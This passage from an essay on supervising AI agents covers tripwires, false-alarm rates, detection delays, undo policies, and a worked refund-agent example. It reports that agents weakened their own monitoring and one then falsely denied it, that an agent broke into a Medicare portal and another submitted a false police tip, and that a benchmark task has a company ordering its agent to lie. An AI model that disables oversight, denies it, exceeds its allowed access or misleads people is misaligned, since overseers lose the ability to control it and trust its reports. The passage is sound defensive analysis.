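To decide how many false alarms are acceptable, an operator needs to estimate how often agents fail. Anthropic's two searches produced very different rates. One search found three intrusions in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and the other found four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, presumably because most of those transcripts came from runs in which Claude had no internet access and could not have broken into anything. An operator who used the lower rate for an agent with internet access would badly underestimate the risk.

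The rate can also change when the same agent moves to a new place, so a test in one place can be a poor guide to how the agent will do in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an office vending machine business that Anthropic had Claude run. It lost money at first, but did much better in Anthropic's offices with improved models and a second agent as its "CEO". The same system then lost more than \$1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

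The failure rate changes again with a new model. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so a rate measured in short tests could be too low for long ones. OpenAI then trained the models to improve, so a rate measured before that training could be too high for the newer model.

A safer agent makes each alarm less likely to be real. In the earlier example, with one real failure in a thousand actions, about 4% of the machine's alarms were real. If a better model fails only once in 10,000 actions and the machine's error rates stay the same, a million actions produce 80 correct alarms and 19,998 false ones, so only about one alarm in 250 is real. The operator is better off overall, but the person answering the alarms has even less reason to take each one seriously.

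The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure, because harmless actions are plentiful. An operator can run a new tripwire without letting it stop anything and check what it would have stopped. If it would have stopped 200 of 10,000 harmless actions, the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. One agent acting every five seconds produces 10,000 actions in about 14 hours. Deciding which actions were harmless takes longer, but the operator can concentrate on the ones the tripwire flagged.

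False stops also usually do less damage than they would in flight. Anthropic says that the software company Gusto uses auto mode by default and that the classifier denies at least one action in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions. Some of those denials were presumably correct, but fighter pilots would probably not keep a system that took the controls on one flight in ten. The order of priorities behind Auto GCAS, which put preventing collisions last, may therefore not suit an agent whose work can easily wait.

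### The ground does not react, but an agent may

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the monitoring of their own activity. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely denied it. The cases happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not class them among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

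OpenAI says the behaviour could be a harmless form of excessive persistence, but that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. The cause matters for deciding how to train the next model, but less to an operator whose monitor has stopped working. An agent that treats a safeguard as an obstacle to its task can remove it even without a goal of escaping oversight.

A mountain cannot switch off Auto GCAS, and although pilots can, its designers provided that switch and planned for pilots to use it. An agent may get around a safeguard in a way its operator never considered. The false denial also shows why the operator shouldn't rely on an agent to report whether its monitor is working. Something outside the agent's control should check this and raise an alarm if the monitor stops reporting.

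*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports a wider problem from AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. It calls an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The tests don't show how often agents avoid detection in ordinary use.

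Test results can go out of date sooner for AI monitors than for Auto GCAS. The Air Force's test flights from 2010 are still good evidence about Auto GCAS because the hazard, hitting the ground, has not changed. An unchanged monitor that caught 95% of failures by last year's agents might catch a much smaller share of failures by this year's. The operator therefore has to repeat the test with each new model and include attempts to avoid or disable the monitor.

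An agent can also help by noticing its own mistake and stopping. The model that scanned 9,000 targets stopped once it concluded, without anyone telling it, that the system it had broken into was not part of the exercise. Stopping was better than continuing, but the intrusion had already happened, and an operator cannot rely on an agent to notice its mistakes.

### Harm that nobody notices for weeks

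When two aircraft collide, people know almost immediately. An agent can do harm that looks like ordinary activity to everyone involved.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (date from CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

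That was 81 days later. When the police looked through the site's records, they found that the tip was labeled as spam and had never reached them. A more convincing tip might have wasted investigators' time or raised a family's hopes. Faster reactions would not have helped, because the police had no alarm to react to for almost twelve weeks.

Software would have struggled to recognise the tip as false, but a rule requiring approval before an agent submits any form to an outside website would have caught it, whatever the form contained. In another incident, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Telling an agent to stop is a weaker safeguard than a check that blocks the submission.

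The breach of an Australian government website took even longer to confirm. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June when it failed to get non-public data from one government agency and turned to another, Services Australia, which runs the Medicare public health insurance scheme. It broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, from documents released to parliament:

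| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to staff first seeing it | About 35 hours |
| From staff seeing it to confirming the vulnerability | About 4 days |

The whole sequence took about 88 days. Had Services Australia opened the email immediately, the sequence would have been less than 2% shorter. OpenAI found the breach only through a later review of billions of agent runs, and then took at least four more weeks to tell the agency. The government was also slow to pass on the news, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

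Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. The delay mattered even though the agent had already taken the data, because Services Australia could not fix a weakness it didn't know about, and someone else might have found it in the meantime.

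A monitor that followed the whole run might have prevented the breach. The agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the first agency was an early sign of trouble, and a pause at that point would have kept it from reaching the second agency. Revoking its credentials would not have stopped it, because it got into the portal without an account or password.

Detection was slow in other cases too. One of Anthropic's four intrusions happened in January, and the company identified it in August. Fortune reports that none of the organisations affected by the other three had noticed them before Anthropic made contact. In the timing condition for preventing harm, noticing took far longer than deciding or acting. Auto GCAS avoids this delay because it continuously measures the distance to the ground.

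### Which failures a tripwire can handle

The comparison with aviation fails when nothing measurable separates a harmful action from a harmless one, or when the agent can change the measurement. It works best when a machine can measure the harm as it develops and pausing the agent is safe.

| Failure | Does the comparison hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting thousands of files or records | Yes | The storage system can count deletions and refuse more |
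| Spending too much or flooding people with messages | Yes | The bank or mail system can enforce a limit |
| Uploading code to the wrong place | In part | Software can look up the destination, but may not know what the owner allows |
| Breaking into an outside system | In part | Blocking the network prevents it, but some jobs need the internet |
| Leaving linked changes half finished | In part | A pause is easy, but someone must have planned how to finish or undo the work |
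| Making a false statement in a permitted message | No | True and false messages can look the same to a tripwire |
| Weakening its own monitoring | No | The agent changes the safeguard that should stop it |
| Causing harm that resembles normal work | No | Nothing triggers a response |

Operators can sometimes change a failure's place in this table. If a company lets its agents upload code only to a list of its own private repositories, a tripwire can compare each upload's address with the list instead of having to determine whether the upload is a leak. Keeping the monitor on a system the agent cannot change would make the monitor harder to disable, though the agent might still learn to avoid detection. A false statement to a customer is harder to deal with, because the agent has permission to write the message and only someone who knows the facts can tell it is wrong.

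## Decisions that remain for human reviewers

Human review works best when the agent has to wait for it. A person who knows the facts can catch a false statement to a customer, but only if there is time to read the message before it goes out. The agent has to wait while people set its permissions and limits, approve its plan, or decide whether to allow an action that software has held or to restart the agent after a stop. People can also audit the agent's records afterwards, which rarely has to happen within seconds. The supervisor of three air taxis has a similar job, checking flight plans and choosing diversions while each aircraft handles its own emergencies.

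### Plans and permission prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, perhaps because a plan covers the whole task in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts. A user who asked for a new login page can easily see that a plan to replace the customer database goes too far, but a single command from the middle of that work might look routine.

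However, the two rates could differ even if people reviewed plans and commands equally well. A plan can be unsatisfactory in many more ways than a command, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds. People who ask for a plan first may also be more careful in general.

Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence that people review prompts badly, but it did not cover plans. An operator could run the same test on plans, for example by planting a step that deletes the original records before anyone has checked the copies.

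Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the same large technology company. Many of the 17 treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Turning the approved plan into limits that software enforces would be safer. If the plan lists three files to change, a per-action check can hold any change to a fourth.

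People can also review long tasks in stages. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The shorter time makes sense because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, but the result doesn't show that people caught more harmful actions.

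### Control before and after the action

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting more human control before and after the agent's work. Its example is an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. She would lose most of the agent's benefit if she approved every reply, but she would often discover harm too late if she only looked at overall patterns.

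One proposal is that the person using an agent write down in advance what it is for, what it may and may not do, which values and commitments it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to them. The person then inspects the agent's work and revises these instructions. Suppose a teacher's agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are her students. When she sees the pattern, she realises that she should have told the agent to protect time for students.

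Mitchell and colleagues argue that people also need to supervise agents by assessing their actions in real time. Nobody can list every failure beforehand, and testing many long sequences is expensive. Reviewing only the finished output misses some errors.

People can set limits in advance without a deadline, and software can enforce them almost immediately. Reviewing the agent's actions afterwards works if the harm builds up slowly. With a weekly check, an agent could turn students away for about a week, which the group leader could probably put right. But the check would come too late if the agent had sent an unpublished manuscript to a journalist.

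Mitchell and colleagues are right that limits set in advance will miss some failures, but a person watching the agent might not catch them either. In the database example, even the reviewer with no queue needed 75 seconds, enough time for a typical agent to take 15 more actions. Live supervision can work when harm takes several minutes to develop, or when the agent waits for the reviewer.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents live, perhaps because the tasks they gave them were often small. When they noticed a mistake, they could not reliably correct the agent partway through, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

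Baum and colleagues want tripwires to call in a person during the run, and Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend limits on what an agent may do without approval. The hard case is a harmful action that nobody foresaw. If the agent must wait before any irreversible action that a rule hasn't specifically cleared, a reviewer has time to notice a problem that no rule describes.

### Making time for a decision

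The simplest way to give reviewers more time is to delay the action. If an email waits two minutes before it is sent, the time budget is two minutes. That would be enough for the reviewer who needed 75 seconds, but not for the distracted one who needed 165. The delay also helps only if something draws a reviewer's attention to the email before it is sent.

An agent can also stage its changes. It might prepare a new price list in a private copy of a website so that a person can check it before customers see it. This works well when the copy shows the whole result, but less well when publishing the list has effects the copy doesn't show, such as triggering automatic orders from other companies.

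Undo gives people time after the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions by how hard they are to reverse and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act freely |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
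| Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without authorisation |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state, the agent or its user has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action may fail all three conditions even if the software offers an "undo" button for it.

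Undo can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited it. Restoring the saved copy erased the second person's work in all eight cases. A method that removed only the agent's edit worked in the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits changed the same line, so the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

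Designers have to prepare to undo an action before an agent takes it. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that save what they need to reverse an action, then act, and keep a reversal script ready. For example, such a tool would copy a database's structure and contents before deleting it. A script cannot take back a delivered email or a completed payment, so those actions need a delay or an approval instead.

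*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, also treats an action as low-risk if the agent's credentials strictly limit where it can reach. For example, an upload can't be undone, but it is low-risk if the agent can upload only to named destinations. Commands on a general command line are neither reversible nor limited in this way, so L3M requires review of each one by default.

An agent can keep working on other tasks while one of its actions is held for review. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves the held action with all its details, sends it to a reviewer, and notifies the agent when the reviewer decides. If a reviewer takes 20 minutes over one customer's request, that customer has to wait, but the agent can keep serving everyone else.

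Conditions may change during those 20 minutes, so the system in *Right to History* (2026) checks the agent's permissions again after a person approves the action. It can also treat no response within a set time as a refusal. For a payment, the software should also check again that nobody else has made it.

### Assigning a refund agent's actions

In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a refund agent must first verify the customer, look up the order and read the policy. It must confirm that the customer is eligible before it moves any money, refund exactly the authorised amount, and tell the customer only what it has evidence for. Suppose an online shop uses such an agent for 600 requests a day (the numbers are invented). The agent pays 500 refunds of up to \$50, averaging \$30, and refuses 70 requests. The remaining 30 are larger or unusual. Each refund waits an hour before the money leaves.

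| Action | Time budget | Can the shop undo it? | Can software recognise a mistake? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a customer an order | None | No | Yes, it knows whether the customer passed the identity check | Rule |
| Pay up to \$50 | One hour | Yes, until the money leaves | Yes, for the amount, the destination and duplicates | Rule |
| Pay many refunds in a short time | One hour | Yes, until the money leaves | Yes, the payment system can add them up | Circuit breaker |
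| Pay a large or unusual refund | About a day | Yes, the payment hasn't started | Often not | Delayed human approval |
| Reply in live chat | Seconds | No | Partly, by comparing the reply with the shop's records | Classifier |
| Refuse a refund | Several days | Yes, by paying later | Rarely from one case | Later audit |

A rule suits ordinary payments because the shop can state exactly what it allows. A refund must go to the original payment method, must not exceed the price, and must not repeat an earlier refund. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a \$500 limit by asking an agent for a \$1,200 refund. No refund above \$500 went through in 60 trials, but in nine the agent paid a partial refund within the limit, although the customer had not agreed to accept less. Preventing those nine payments would have required another rule, such as one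 requiring the customer's agreement.

A fixed limit also treats very different refunds alike. In a simulation of five customer-service situations, *Insuring Every Action* (2026) found that a fixed cap reduced the average loss only from \$302 to \$287. The loss fell to \$147 with a gate that allowed riskier types of action only as the operator raised a risk budget. This gate also gave the agent slightly more freedom than the cap did. The simulation counted wrongly refusing a customer as a loss, so the gate could not do well by refusing everyone.

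The shop's normal refunds come to about \$1,500 an hour over a ten-hour day, so it sets a circuit breaker at \$3,000 in any hour. Suppose the agent malfunctions at noon and approves a \$30 refund every second. The breaker trips within 100 seconds, and the first wrong refund won't be paid until one o'clock, so a reviewer has about 58 minutes to cancel them. If the shop paid refunds immediately, up to \$3,000 would already be gone.

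The reviewer also decides when to restart the agent. Staff can handle urgent refunds by hand in the meantime, so the restart can wait until someone has found the cause. During the hour's delay, the agent should not tell customers that their money is on its way, because that would be false if the refund were cancelled.

People decide on the 30 large or unusual refunds each day. The amount alone is not a good way to identify these refunds. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) reports that a worker at a Chinese e-commerce platform said software should not generally approve refunds for goods the customer keeps, because such claims can indicate abuse. At four minutes each, the 30 decisions take two hours a day, while reviewing all 530 refunds by hand would take more than 35 hours.

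Reviewers need the right information as well as time. A test case in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) involves a customer who has returned 15 of 30 orders, which looks suspicious. The full history shows that she exchanged all 15 for a larger size. A reviewer who saw only the 50% return rate might refuse her as quickly as a classifier would.

Replies are the hardest to protect because a customer in a live chat won't wait for a reviewer. A classifier can check some statements against the shop's records, such as whether a refund exists, but it needs the right standard. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which the company tells its agent never to admit denying a refund and to say instead that the request is with the finance department, though nobody has sent it there. A classifier would approve this lie if it checked only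 whether the agent obeyed the company, but could block it if it checked whether finance had actually been sent a request.

Refusals can wait for an audit because the shop can still pay later. If a reviewer checks 20 of the 70 refusals each day and 5% of all refusals are wrong, the sample will include at least one wrong refusal on about 64% of days, and will almost certainly include one within a week. Checking 20 refusals and 20 small refunds at three minutes each takes another two hours. The reviewer still has to recognise the mistake, and customers can help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving each action an identifier so that anyone affected can dispute it without access to the agent's internal records.

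### Keeping reviewers able to step in

A reviewer who sees only 30 difficult refunds a day may forget what ordinary ones look like. Mitchell and colleagues link this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more work, people get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene.

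Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had this problem with code. One spent a long time trying to change a font size because an agent had written the program and the developer didn't know how it worked. This is one person's account and doesn't prove a lasting loss of skill. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI use, so supervising agents may not cause the same decline, or cause it at the same speed.

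Better displays alone may not make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of people checking agents' work (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An operator could rely too much on reviewers who have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

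Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. At the shop, each reviewer could handle ten ordinary requests a day from start to finish. For some held refunds, they could also record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would make them less likely to agree with it by default. Rotating staff between reviewing and ordinary customer service would give them practice and a rest from approvals.

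Planted errors can show whether reviewers are still catching mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees. A shop that punishes every missed test may teach its reviewers to reject anything doubtful, which would hurt honest customers. It would do better to use the results to decide when reviewers need a break, more training or fewer cases.

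### Who answers for a wrong threshold

When an agent causes harm, the timing condition is a fairer test of the reviewer's responsibility than whether they were the last person who could have pressed a button. If an attentive person with the same screen and queue could not have responded in time, the reviewer should not take the blame. Whoever relied on that reviewer as a safeguard should explain why they expected the safeguard to work.

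Baum and colleagues distinguish between having to answer for harm and deserving blame for it. The person who sets an agent's limits owes an explanation even if the harm was unforeseeable, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. They deserve blame only if they can neither justify the choice nor offer a good excuse.

The shop manager who controls the \$3,000 limit should be accountable for it. The manager would deserve blame for setting it at \$30,000 without checking normal refunds if the shop then lost \$25,000 in an hour. If the manager had based the \$3,000 limit on a year of records and a new kind of fraud stayed just below it, an explanation and a better limit might be enough. Senior executives should also be accountable if they ordered the higher limit to avoid interruptions.

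If the manager chose a sensible limit and the software failed to enforce it, the software's provider should answer for any resulting harm. According to Baum and colleagues, several parties can be fully answerable for the same harm, so a fault in the software doesn't automatically excuse a careless manager. Their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and they leave organisations and groups of supervisors for later work. A company therefore has to decide for itself who may set, raise and review each limit, and should write this down before anything goes wrong.

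Who should compensate a customer is a separate question. The company that chose to use the agent is usually better able to pay than an individual reviewer, and it can try to recover the money from the provider. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are already making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the agent, and the organisation that uses the agent. These may be three different companies.

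Written limits and regular audits can also create what Baum and colleagues call an illusion of control, in which a company has all the right documents but nobody really supervises the agent. A company can check for this by looking at what changed after past audits. If reviewers have found dozens of wrong refunds and the shop has never changed a rule, threshold or instruction, the audits are probably not controlling the agent.
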